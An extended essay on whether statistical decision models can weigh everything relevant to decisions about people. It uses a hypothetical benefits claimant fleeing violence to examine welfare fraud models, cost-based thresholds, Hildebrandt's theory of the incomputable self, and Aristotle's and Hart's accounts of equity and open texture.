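# Moral considerations that statistical decision models may miss, and the case for keeping human judgement

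## How statistical models decide about people, and what "incomputable" can mean

A statistical decision model uses patterns in past data to estimate something about a case, then turns the estimate into a decision or a recommendation. Hospitals use such models to sort patients by risk. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes their use by courts in the United States and Britain for bail and sentencing, by lenders for mortgages, and by public agencies for child protection and welfare. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model can take account of everything that ought to bear on a decision about a person, and about whether a human official with the power to overrule it would do any better. Many of those who doubt that a model can do so use the word "incomputable", but they mean different things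 by it.

### One claim, from record to score

Suppose a city benefits office wants to use a computer to flag claims that may be fraudulent. One claimant, Ruth, has given one address on her claim, another to her bank and a third to her child's school. She closed a joint account in March, changed her phone number twice and missed two interviews. All of this happened because she left a violent partner in the spring. She slept at her sister's and then in a refuge, and she left the old address on her claim because she was afraid he would learn the new one. She was entitled to every payment she received.

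The office begins by choosing what to predict. Fraud involves intent, which no database records, so the office needs a measurable stand-in that its old files do contain, called the target variable. It could be "an investigator found a false statement" or "the claimant received money the law did not allow". Ruth's old address makes her a fraud case under the first definition but not the second, so the office is making a moral choice when it picks one, before anyone has touched the data.

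Real offices face the same difficulty. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city built a model to predict which welfare applications were "investigation worthy" and admitted that its staff had applied that label subjectively. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a worse mismatch in a Latin American country's child-welfare system. Officials presented the model's scores as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model estimated how close the child was to one particular administrative intervention. In such data, a child in trouble whom the agency never reached would count as being at no risk.

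The model makes its estimate from recorded properties called features. Amsterdam used 15. Rotterdam used 315, including the length of a person's last romantic relationship and caseworkers' opinions of the claimant, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Ruth's office has columns for addresses, accounts and missed interviews, but none for why interviews were missed. What an office records is therefore a moral choice too, though adding a column may not fix the problem. In Rotterdam, a caseworker's comment that someone showed low self-esteem counted in the model as a reason for suspicion, though a colleague might have taken it as a sign of vulnerability.

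The office then needs training data, which consists of old cases with known features and outcomes. A learning algorithm searches for the function that best predicts the outcomes from the features. But the office knows the outcomes only for people it has investigated, who were not a fair sample. In Amsterdam's training data, more than half the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the old manual process had flagged about 7 per cent of recipients. Scantamburlo and colleagues write that a model's error rates will probably stay close to those in testing if future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. An unfair sample breaks that condition. If the office has hardly ever investigated people fleeing violence, it has little basis for scoring them. It could leave such claims out of the system, but deciding which cases the model covers is again a moral matter.

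The finished model gives each claim an estimated probability, p = P(Y = 1 | X = x), which is the probability that the target variable Y is positive given that the features X take the values x. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on the statistics of such systems, compares this to a lookup table that lists how often the outcome occurred for each combination of features. If Ruth's p is 0.3, then about thirty of every hundred claimants whose records look like hers received money they should not have. That can be true without settling whether Ruth is one of the thirty. If the table had included a column for refuge stays, she would have been in a different row with a different p, which could have been equally accurate.

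### Where the threshold comes from

A probability is not yet a decision. The office has to say how high p must be before it investigates, and the usual answer comes from the costs of the two possible errors. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here the investigation of an honest claimant, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, here a fraud that goes unexamined. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the office investigates, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Investigating is the cheaper course, or at least no dearer, when

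(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), and so the office should act when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this reasoning to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a needless investigation costs as much as a missed fraud, the threshold is one half. The threshold rises as needless investigations become more costly relative to missed frauds.

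The office estimates that a needless investigation wastes £300 of staff time and that a missed fraud loses £1,200, so the threshold is 300 / 1,500, or 0.2. Ruth's p of 0.3 is above it. Investigating her has an expected cost of £210, and leaving her alone has an expected cost of £360. But the office has counted only its own money. Investigators in Amsterdam could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, and an investigator who visits Ruth's registered address will find the man she fled. If the office prices that danger at £2,500, C_FP becomes £2,800 and the threshold becomes 2,800 / 4,000, or 0.7. Ruth's p is still 0.3, which is now well below the threshold. The decision changed because someone changed their view of how bad it is to frighten or endanger an honest person, and no amount of data on past fraud could have settled that question.

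Mathematically, the office could set a separate threshold for each record, keeping 0.2 for most claimants and using 0.7 for people in Ruth's position. But it would have to know who those people are, and Ruth's record has no column showing that she is one of them.

*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the formula also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30 per cent of the cases scored 0.3 turn out positive. A score that only ranks people is not enough. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) identifies another weakness: the standard method decides every case, with no option to abstain when the prediction is uncertain. An office can add that option and pass uncertain claims to a caseworker, but it must then decide how uncertain a prediction has to be before a caseworker takes over.

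In practice, thresholds are set more roughly than the formula suggests. Rotterdam ranked every recipient and investigated roughly the top thousand each year, which set a threshold without anyone having to decide how bad a needless investigation is. Amsterdam used a cut-off of 0.56. Its scores were not true probabilities, because the training data was lopsided, but if they had been, the cut-off would have implied that the city considered a needless investigation about 1.3 times as bad as a missed one (0.56 / 0.44). Lighthouse Reports concluded from the pilot that the cut-off was too low, because too many people were flagged and too many of them wrongly.

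The formula also has no term for who bears the errors. Amsterdam's first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, and reweighted the training data to do so. In the 2023 live pilot the bias reversed, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged. Investigations mostly increased, the rate of justified ones barely changed, and the city shelved the project that November. The city could have chosen another definition of fairness, but when groups differ in their true rates, improving fairness by one definition generally worsens it by another.

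In these systems, a high score leads to an inquiry, and a person decides the claim. The Dutch Algorithm Register records that an enforcement employee checked each label Amsterdam's model assigned. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model to select claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, and that the department says staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier, the department had told a member of parliament that it does not use machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The two statements are compatible because a review of a claim's accuracy is not a fraud referral, but a claimant like Ruth may not feel much difference.

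### Rules, trained predictors and language models

Ruth's office could have bought a different kind of system, and the arguments about human judgement apply differently to each.

In a hand-written rule system, officials write the conditions and programmers turn them into code, with no learning involved. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula of this sort, raising debts against benefit recipients by averaging their income. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) retrospectively validated some other ways of apportioning income but expressly excluded Robodebt's averaging. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Classification*, explains the general weakness of such systems: the institution must settle every criterion in advance, and evidence that fits no field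 is left out. In the chapter's example, an assessment of who should get a state-paid caregiver included a question about foot problems, and the assessor recorded that one person had none because that person was an amputee.

Lawyers would say that such software can encode rules but has trouble with standards. A rule attaches a fixed result to a fact that officials can check, as in "a claimant must report a change of address within 14 days". A standard gives a general criterion and leaves whoever decides the case to judge what meets it, as in "unless there was a reasonable excuse". Discretion, which is distinct from both, is the authority to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open, or to depart from a rule for good reason.

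Australian law on benefit debts combines a rule, a standard and discretion. The rule is that financial hardship alone can never justify waiving a debt for special circumstances, according to *Waiver of debt on the basis of special circumstances* in the official manual, Guides to Social Policy Law. "Special circumstances" is itself a standard. Officials also have discretion, because once they find that the conditions hold, they may cancel the whole debt or only a part, say 20 or 50 per cent. The manual includes an example of a claimant much like Ruth, who makes a false statement because she fears violence from her partner. She need not prove the fear; the official asks whether, given that fear, her conduct was justified.

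A trained predictor, like the one in Ruth's office, learns the weights for its features from data, so nobody has to write out the conditions. Some predictors are trained to reproduce past human judgements, such as teachers' essay grades, and others to estimate an outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. In both cases the features are fixed beforehand, and Ruth's score depends on what happened in other people's cases.

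A large language model can read the whole file, including letters and caseworkers' notes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares such a system with a trained predictor for checking payments of SNAP, the American food benefit. The predictor uses household size, income, shelter costs and a few other numbers to estimate the chance that a payment is wrong by more than a set tolerance ($56 in 2024). It ranks cases but doesn't show where the mistake is. The language model would compare pay stubs, typed entries and written policy, and point the reviewer to a specific discrepancy. It would miss income from a job that the applicant never mentioned and the documents don't show, whereas a high risk score can be a sign of such an omission. In the simulation, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with the language model. That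 result assumes that the language model catches 80 per cent of the errors visible in the file. No deployment has yet shown this, but *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake) reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that flags problems in food-benefit cases.

If Ruth's file contains a letter from the refuge, a language model can read it, but the rule system has no field for it and the predictor has no column. So the objection that nobody can list the relevant facts in advance is strongest against hand-written rules and still holds against a predictor. Against a language model, the objection would have to be that it will not give the letter its proper weight, which people can test. The objection that Ruth should not suffer for what strangers with similar records did applies most to the predictor. If she has told nobody about her situation, none of these systems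 can learn of it from the file, and either a caseworker or an automated system with the authority to write to claimants has to ask her.

### Four senses of "incomputable"

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who made the word "incomputable" prominent in this debate, uses it in her own way. The word has at least four meanings in the wider literature.

- Undecidable by any algorithm. No program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.
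- Not formalisable, meaning that nobody can put the consideration fully into explicit variables, rules or data. "Special circumstances" is the courts' own example: an Australian tribunal held in 1984 that the expression is "by its very nature incapable of precise or exhaustive definition".
- Not predictable. Nobody can forecast next week's lottery numbers, or say with any confidence where Ruth will be living in two years.
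- Not fit to be settled by calculation. Suppose Ruth's p were 0.95 and perfectly calibrated. Many people would still think it wrong to stop her payments on that number without hearing her.

Writers often infer one of these senses of "incomputable" from another, but the inferences are invalid. The halting problem is undecidable, yet mathematicians have formalised it completely, so undecidability does not show that something cannot be stated formally. It also does not show that caseworkers can solve problems that algorithms cannot.

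A judgement can also be predictable without being formalisable. Nobody can define special circumstances exhaustively, but the Australian manual lists factors that tribunals have tended to accept, including homelessness, addiction and family violence. A model trained on enough past rulings might predict new ones fairly well without containing a definition. But it would predict only what tribunals decide, and their decisions may be wrong. The law can also change after the model is trained. The Department of Social Services' ministerial statement *New powers to waive social security debts for victim-survivors of coercive control* announced that officials would be able to consider coercion and financial abuse when a debtor had knowingly made a false statement. The amended waiver took effect in December 2025, so rulings made before then are a poor guide to new cases.

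Unpredictability is no reason to prefer a human judge who cannot predict the outcome either. Nor does it make calculation improper. Nobody can foresee which house will burn down, yet few people mind that insurers set premiums by formula. The last sense of "incomputable" can apply even when the calculation succeeds. Someone can object to stopping Ruth's payments on a score of 0.95 while accepting that the office computed the score correctly. That objection does not depend on how good the model is or on any theorem about the limits of algorithms.

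### The main positions

Hildebrandt holds that no data profile captures the first-person side of identity, which can always be computed in more than one way, and that institutions must therefore keep rival models of the same person open to challenge. Moral particularists deny that moral judgement depends on a stock of general principles, and defenders of individual justice want officials to decide each case on its own merits. Both hold that somebody must be free to act on a reason that no rule lists. Supporters of the redundancy thesis reply that once models are good enough, human intervention in their decisions adds nothing or does harm. Others would keep a human decision-maker even where the model is more accurate, because they think a person who stands to lose something important should get the decision from someone who can answer for it. A last group considers the question largely empirical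 and asks how far models have already learned to weigh what the rules leave out.

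## Hildebrandt's argument that the self is incomputable

The main source for the idea of an incomputable self is *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019) by Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher of technology who held chairs in Brussels and Nijmegen. The article presents a theory of privacy, which most people think of as keeping information from others. Hildebrandt thinks privacy also protects a person's freedom to work out who they are while relatives, employers and governments keep offering them answers. In her view, an automated decision can reduce that freedom even if the prediction behind it is accurate.

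### From "I" and "me" to a self with many descriptions

Hildebrandt starts with the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's distinction between two sides of identity. *Idem* is sameness, which includes the features a person shares with others and those that stay with her over time. For Ruth, the claimant who left a violent partner and hid her new address from him, idem includes her date of birth, her bank account and the number of interviews she has missed. *Ipse* is the first-person position from which Ruth looks at those facts and interprets them. Hildebrandt regards the two as perspectives, not as separate parts of a person or things located in the brain. The outside view depends on the inside one, because only someone with a first-person position can take a third-person view of herself or anybody else.

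The American philosopher George Herbert Mead explained why the first-person position is so hard to describe. When I observe myself, I see a "me" with a history, a job and a reputation. I don't see the "I" that observes, and if I try to observe that as well, I only get another "me". Hildebrandt concludes that no data or program can represent the first-person perspective, since anything they represent has already become a "her", a "him" or an "it". She therefore calls the self incomputable in the sense of "not formalisable". She mentions the mathematical theorems on undecidability and on the limits of learning algorithms, but they are not her concern.

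A benefits office could ignore the argument so far, because it only wants to know whether it paid Ruth too much and is not trying to record her "I". An "I" that no description can reach would also seem to need no protection. Hildebrandt therefore needs a reason to think the self is vulnerable, and she finds it in how the "me" forms. People build their "me" from how others address and describe them, and from what Mead called the "generalised other", the shifting set of expectations by which they steer their conduct. His example was a ball game, where a player needs a feel for the rules and for what all the other players will do with them. Ordinary life is harder because people play several games at once and the rules keep changing. The benefits office addresses Ruth as a claimant, the refuge as a survivor and the school as a parent, and she has to form a self that can cope with all of them.

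The sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann called what happens in such encounters "double contingency". Suppose a caseworker phones Ruth and asks whether she still lives at her old address. The caseworker chose the question by guessing what Ruth would think it was for, and Ruth chooses her answer by guessing what the caseworker will make of it. Each guess depends on the other, so neither can be settled first. Ruth may take the question as routine or as an accusation, and her answer will change what the caseworker asks next.

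Hildebrandt argues that the self is incomputable because of how people address one another. She accepts that something is lost when events become data, and that nobody can train a model on the future, but she considers neither the fundamental reason. When another person addresses me as "you", I have to look at myself from that person's position and respond to what I see. Language helps me do this because words are ambiguous enough for me to accept, bend or refuse a description. Hildebrandt uses Hannah Arendt's concept of natality to explain why this process never finishes. Natality is the human capacity to begin something new, which Arendt connected with the fact that everyone arrives in the world as a newcomer and has to learn from scratch. Arendt held that action can break the statistical regularities that behaviour follows.

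Hildebrandt rejects the idea that the self has a "tiny incomputable essence", a private core surrounded by calculable facts such as age and income. Idem and ipse are two perspectives on the whole person, so neither is a separate part. Ruth's address looks like one of the most calculable facts about her, but the old address on her claim could be a lie, a precaution or an oversight, depending on how someone reads her conduct. Other facts about her are open to rereading in the same way. Hildebrandt therefore concludes that anyone can compute Ruth's interactions, but always in more than one way, and that each way produces a different Ruth. In slides for a talk in the same year, also called *Privacy as the Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), Hildebrandt compares this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers can see as facing either of two directions.

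Hildebrandt's last premise is that people exercise their agency by finding their way among these possible identities, so reducing the number of identities open to them reduces their agency. This can happen even when the score is accurate. If the benefits office, the bank and the landlord all relied on the same profile of Ruth, she would meet the same description everywhere and have no other description to set against it.

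### What machine learning assumes about people

Hildebrandt takes her account of machine learning from a textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. In his definition, a program learns if its performance at a task, by some measure, improves with experience. For a program that plays draughts, the task is playing the game, the measure is the percentage of games won, and the experience is practice against itself. The designers assume an ideal target function, which would give every board position its true value for winning. They usually cannot compute that function, so the program looks for an approximation.

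The assumption may hold for draughts, where fixed rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Hildebrandt calls it "simply wrong" for human conduct that isn't constrained by unambiguous rules. She is also suspicious of the wish to believe it, and quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2015 bet that a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about.

Her criticism goes too far, because a model like the one in Ruth's office does not need an exact formula for human conduct. It estimates how often overpayment occurs among claimants with a certain record, and that frequency exists for any group at a given time, whether or not its members follow rules. But she is right that the frequency holds only for that group at that time. If claimants learn that the office counts addresses, some will start giving only one, and the old estimate will no longer be accurate.

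To measure performance, developers also need a set of right answers, called the ground truth. In medicine it may come from doctors' diagnoses, and in a benefits office from investigators' findings. Hildebrandt points out that a model trained on such answers imitates the experts without acquiring their understanding, and that the experts may lose their skill once they hand the work over. A model that imitates the answers more closely also reproduces any bias in them more closely. The answers are often in dispute, since doctors disagree about diagnoses and people who fill in surveys make mistakes or change their minds. Amsterdam's subjective label "investigation worthy" is a ground truth of this kind. If a model matched that label in 95 per cent of cases, this would mainly show that it had learned the investigators' habits.

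Her best-known example is a model, reported by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that was meant to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to send to hospital. The model learned to treat asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as signs of low risk, but doctors saw immediately that all three are signs of high risk. Patients with these conditions had done comparatively well in the data because doctors routinely sent them to hospital. The model had correctly learned what happened to patients who received that care, but it was dangerous to use it to decide whom to send home, because patients sent home would miss the treatment that had kept earlier patients well. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because those patients had received the same care. Hildebrandt adds that if the developers had used a deep neural network, the doctors would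 probably have seen only a score, with no sign that asthma had lowered it.

The example does not depend on anyone's first-person perspective. The developers predicted how patients fared under existing care when they needed to know how patients would fare without it, and a better causal analysis could correct that. A benefits office could make the same mistake. If social workers help some families fill in their forms, those families will rarely be overpaid, and a model may treat having a social worker as a sign of low risk. If the council then withdrew social workers from families with low risk scores, errors would rise among the people the model had rated as safe. The example does support Hildebrandt's demand that people with other kinds of knowledge examine a model before anyone relies on it, since it was the doctors who recognised the problem.

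Her remaining criticism concerns how institutions get their data. In 1994 the researcher Philip Agre contrasted two models of threats to privacy. In the surveillance model, somebody watches people, as a secret police force would. In the capture model, an organisation rearranges an activity so that a computer can track it, which changes the activity itself. Ruth, for example, is moving between her sister's flat and a refuge, but the form she fills in may accept only one address. If so, her record will show a settled home. She may also learn which answers cause trouble and begin to arrange her life, or at least her account of it, to suit the form.

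Hildebrandt fears that people who depend on such systems will absorb their logic, so that the inner self shrinks. She cites Arendt's remark that the trouble with behaviourism is not that its theories are wrong but that they "could become true". Hildebrandt's fear rests on a causal claim about what years of profiling do to people, which she supports with philosophy rather than measurements.

### Agonistic machine learning in a benefits office

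Hildebrandt would keep machine learning but require companies and governments that base decisions on it to explore other ways of turning the same person or event into data, and other ways of modelling it. She calls this agonistic machine learning, borrowing from theorists of democracy such as Chantal Mouffe, who regard continuing disagreement as healthy. "Agonistic" is also a play on "agnostic", since many people believe that a learning algorithm has no biases of its own. Mitchell showed, however, that a learner without prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying a case it has not seen. Some bias is therefore unavoidable, and Hildebrandt wants people to argue about which bias is appropriate and who gets to choose it.

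In Ruth's office the argument would begin before anyone trained a model, with the office stating its purpose and asking whether its data suited that purpose. Hildebrandt cites the medical informatics researcher Johan van der Lei's rule that data should be used only for the purpose for which they were collected. The school, for example, has an address so that teachers can reach a parent, and that address may be a poor guide to where a claimant lives. The office would also bring in people who will bear the consequences, such as claimants' groups, caseworkers and refuge staff. They would probably object to using "an investigator found a false statement" as the target variable, because it counts people in hiding as frauds.

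The office would then build rival models. Say a hundred claimants have records like Ruth's, and thirty of them were overpaid. The original model gives each of them a 0.3 probability of overpayment. The revised model adds a column for stays in a refuge. If ten of the hundred, including Ruth, have had such a stay, and only one of those ten was overpaid, the revised model gives Ruth 1/10, or 0.1, and the other ninety claimants 29/90, or about 0.32. A third model uses the revised features but predicts false statements instead of overpayment. If eight of the ten made a false statement by leaving an old address on their claims, it gives Ruth 0.8.

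All three models can be perfectly calibrated. At its original threshold of 0.2, the office would investigate Ruth on a score of 0.3 or 0.8, but not on a score of 0.1. This is what Hildebrandt means when she says that the same person can be computed in different ways and that the differences matter.

Hildebrandt draws on a proposal by the social scientists Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts to stop Ruth's office from trying many models and publishing the most flattering result. Under the proposal, researchers may experiment freely as long as they disclose the full sequence of choices they made and report performance by several measures. To claim that they have confirmed a result, they must have publicly registered the data preparation, model, measures and predictions beforehand. The office could register its design, run the model on new claims without acting on the scores, and then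 publish how many honest claimants the model would have flagged and how many of those had fled violence.

Once the system was in use, the office would tell Ruth that a model had flagged her and what would have led to a different result. Such explanations usually tell people what they should change, but Hildebrandt wants them to raise the possibility that the developers should change the model instead. Ruth could challenge the score herself or let an organisation do it for her. If the office then stopped her payments, it would have to give a legal justification, which is different from an explanation of the software. A court does not justify a judgment by describing what the judge had for breakfast, even if breakfast influenced it. Similarly, the office could explain exactly how it arrived at 0.95 without citing a legal ground for ending Ruth's benefit.

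Under this proposal, a more sympathetic result may require collecting more personal data, a drawback Hildebrandt does not discuss. The model that gives Ruth the lowest score uses the fact that she stayed in a refuge, which she has good reason to keep out of a government database. The proposal also sets no limit on the number of models an office could build, and when they disagree, somebody has to decide which one counts.

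### Text-driven and data-driven law

In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, Hildebrandt argues that modern law owes much of its character to writing and print. A legislature that publishes a statute cannot correct each reader's misunderstandings. Readers have to interpret the text, and when they disagree, an independent court settles the dispute and gives reasons. Ambiguity lets the law adapt to circumstances that the legislature did not foresee, and it lets citizens contest an official's reading. If the statute excuses a claimant who had a "reasonable excuse", Ruth's lawyer can argue that hiding from a violent man is one, even though no list of excuses mentions it.

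Hildebrandt's *Code-Driven Law* (2020) compares this with norms that officials or companies write as software. Her examples include a system that halts benefit payments whenever it flags someone as a probable fraud, using a threshold coded in advance. A programmer has to remove a rule's ambiguity before the program can run, so whoever writes the code also interprets the rule and applies it to every future case. In data-driven systems, patterns in past decisions or behaviour partly determine how the rule is interpreted. Either way, the treatment of an unforeseen case has already been settled. Agencies can allow appeals on grounds such as unreasonableness, but that brings back the ambiguity they had removed. Hildebrandt expects many such appeals and thinks legislatures will be tempted to restrict them.

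She concludes that law is not computable "in any final sense", because people can compute a text in different ways, with different results for those who live under it. Her argument about persons has the same form. She thinks a court must hold general rules and the singular case in tension. She rejects rigid rule-following, but also *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit* (justice in the individual case), which she equates with arbitrary rule, so she does not side with everyone who wants officials to decide each case on its merits.

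Hildebrandt's later work broadens the 2019 position and makes it somewhat stricter. In her slides *Privacy as the Right to an Incomputable Self* (2021), she extends the claim from persons to everything that matters. She argues that such things are not computable but that people can make them computable, in different ways. She also introduces "Question Zero", which is whether to use machine learning for a particular purpose at all. In 2019 she had raised that question in a footnote and hoped that agonistic machine learning would help to answer it. By 2021 she presented it as part of a legal duty to anticipate violations of fundamental rights.

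Hildebrandt also gives human judgement a more definite job. In *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning* (2022), she borrows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's term "explication" for the work of interpreting what an action means. She proposes treating a model's false positives and false negatives, which developers normally try to minimise, as signals that a case needs this sort of attention. Under this proposal, the office would ask what Ruth was doing when she left the old address on her claim, and would use the model partly to find people like her. But the office only learns that Ruth is a false positive after someone has looked into her case.

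### What the argument proves, and what it leaves open

The claim that no record contains a first-person perspective is hard to dispute, but it implies little about benefit claims. The claim that there are several ways to compute the same person is also true, as Ruth's three scores show. But a bridge or a storm can also be modelled in several ways, so the existence of different models cannot by itself explain why people deserve special protection.

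Unlike a storm, Ruth can learn how the office has described her, disagree with it and act differently because of it, and she has an interest in being able to do so. This part of the argument comes from double contingency, and it supports a right to contest. Hildebrandt's own conclusion is close to that. She ends the 2019 article with a right to reject computation, "and/or" to be computed in alternative ways. An office could satisfy the second half by running another model, without involving a caseworker. If Ruth rejected computation altogether, a person would presumably have to decide, but only at her request. Hildebrandt also writes that an automated decision should be justifiable independently of how the system reached it, which assumes that some automated decisions can be lawful. In 2020 her minimum requirements were a right to appeal, an explanation, a legal justification and an independent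 court to hear complaints. These requirements put human judges at the end of the process but do not specify who or what makes the first decision.

Anyone who wants to conclude that a human must decide needs further premises:

- The office owes Ruth a hearing, in which someone addresses her and she can answer, before it decides and not merely on appeal.
- Only a human being can give her that hearing.
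- The officials who would do it have the time to listen and the power to depart from the score.
- The hearing is worth the errors, delay and expense that it adds.

Hildebrandt's philosophy gives some support to the first two. The others are largely empirical, and her argument about the self is not relevant to them.

A more direct argument for keeping human judgement appeals to legal authority. According to *The limits of artificial intelligence in legal speech*, a binding legal act is a performative, an utterance that brings about what it states, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. On this view, only authorised humans may perform such acts, though software may assist them. But legislatures decide whom to authorise, and they could choose to authorise software. Hildebrandt treats it as an open question when a fully automated decision counts as the valid decision of a public body.

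### Officials, predictability and machines that talk

Human officials also see people in the third person. Ruth's caseworker may know her only from a file, and may describe her as evasive or unreliable. Rotterdam's caseworkers recorded opinions about claimants, which the city's fraud model used as features. Hildebrandt's premises imply that an official can't capture Ruth's "I" any more than a database can.

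Her best reply is that she never asked officials to capture it. She asks that somebody address Ruth, so that Ruth's response can change how the official sees the case. A caseworker who asks why Ruth missed two interviews may learn about the refuge, and may realise that the office was asking the wrong question. This is a good defence of hearings, but not of having an official approve scores from a screen. Hildebrandt seems to accept this. In 2020 she asked whether a decision still counts as automated when the human who makes it does not really understand it or lacks the power to deviate from the software's output.

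Another objection is that people, and the courts that judge them, are often predictable. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) discusses *The Legal Singularity* (2023), in which Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie look forward to a legal order where computers resolve practically any legal question at once. They report that their models predict outcomes with more than 90 per cent accuracy in one area of American tax law. They class Hildebrandt with critics who believe that law has an unquantifiable essence, and answer that computational law works with the same established rules and facts as any lawyer does.

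The charge of essentialism does not apply to Hildebrandt's account of the self, which explicitly denies a hidden core. Predictability does not refute that account either, because idem includes everything that stays the same about a person, so she expects regularities. Nor is her claim about established facts and rules refuted along with theirs, because in Ruth's case the dispute is over what the facts amount to. Markou adds that a model's accuracy on past outcomes is little evidence of how it will perform when a court extends old law to new facts. A court can overturn an old precedent with a single new one, but a single new case barely changes a trained model.

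Hildebrandt's further reply is less convincing. In 2020 she argued that predictions change the conduct they predict, so that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. In 2019 she had warned that people adapt to profiling until they fit it. The first effect makes models less accurate and the second more accurate. Both may occur, but unless she can say when to expect each, she can count a failed prediction in favour of her theory and explain away a successful one by saying that profiling has already done its damage.

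The hardest objection is that language models can address people. In 2019 Hildebrandt contrasted a world of text, where meaning is open to argument, with a world of data, where it is not, but a language model is built from data and works in text. It can write to Ruth, ask about the missed interviews and revise its assessment based on her reply. Judges have used language models too. *“Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) reports that the English appeal judge Colin Birss put a ChatGPT summary of an area of law into a judgment, and that the American judge Kevin Newsom has consulted language models about the meaning of key terms.

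In her lecture *Abduction in LLMs* (2023), Hildebrandt argues that language models do not engage in speech acts, any more than a script does. They have no surroundings to point to, no awareness and no access to a world outside their data, and they do not have to live with the consequences of their output. She accepts that this output can have real effects, depending on how people deploy it. In Radboud University's interview *Computer output always lags behind; law is forward-looking*, she warns that systems trained on the past could fossilise the law. If such systems are worth having at all, she wants lawyers and computer scientists to design them together.

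Some philosophers agree with her about what such a system lacks. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for each other, that this care is a form of respect, and that we do not owe language models the same respect. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues instead that theories of communication built around human speakers need revising now that language models take part. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents the choice as a dilemma: either these machines do not really speak, or we must broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them.

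Hildebrandt's reply is weaker for a benefits office than in general. Her point about access to the world applies to a model that only continues a text, but a system that writes to Ruth and checks her answer with the refuge receives information that was not in its training data. Hildebrandt also writes in her 2019 article that groups and institutions, including governments, can address a person. When the office sends Ruth a letter, it is addressing her, whether a clerk or a language model drafted the letter. If her answer can change the decision, she has some of what Hildebrandt wanted for her. Researchers can test how often such answers change decisions by giving the system cases with and without the crucial explanation. But the letter cannot give Ruth a person who has heard her and will answer to her for the result. If she is owed one, the reason has to come from a theory of responsibility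 rather than from the incomputability of the self.

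## Moral and legal reasons that no rule lists in advance

A much older argument for keeping human judgement than Hildebrandt's depends only on how people make rules, not on how they address one another. Legislators and officials write a rule before they see the cases it will govern, and sooner or later a case comes up in which following the rule would be wrong. Suppose Ruth's benefits office required anyone who left an old address on a claim for more than 14 days to repay what they had received. Whoever wrote that rule was probably thinking of people who hide a move to collect more rent support, but Ruth left her old address on the claim so that a violent man would not learn her new one.

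### Why rules run out

Aristotle discusses this problem in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is correct. The lawgiver therefore lays down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in some. Aristotle attributes these errors to the nature of human action, not to the law or the lawgiver. When an exception arises, it is right to correct the law as the lawgiver would have done if he had been present. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler used in Lesbian masonry, which bent to fit each stone.

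In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle gives the example of a law against wounding people with weapons. The legislator has to use broad terms because "a lifetime would be too short" to list every kind and size of weapon. A man who hits someone while wearing a ring is then guilty under the words of the law, though Aristotle thinks he is really innocent. Judging equitably means considering what the lawgiver meant, what the accused intended and "the whole story". Aristotle also notes that legislators leave some gaps by oversight and others knowingly, so they sometimes count on a later judge to fill them.

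The modern version of the argument comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A rule that forbids vehicles in a public park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) argues that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where someone has to take responsibility for deciding. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he calls this feature of rules open texture. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann had already used the term for concepts in general. Waismann, quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, observes that people define gold well enough to tell it from other metals but leave unsettled all other doubts about what counts as gold.

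Hart did not think better drafting would solve the problem, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of circumstances and so have not fully decided what they want. The people who banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars. They never thought about a child in an electric toy car, so they never decided whether the child's pleasure was worth a little noise. If the world had only a finite number of features, and legislators knew them all and every way they could combine, they could settle every case in advance. The database in Ruth's office has a fixed number of columns, so the model can score every possible record, but the people in the database can have circumstances that no column records.

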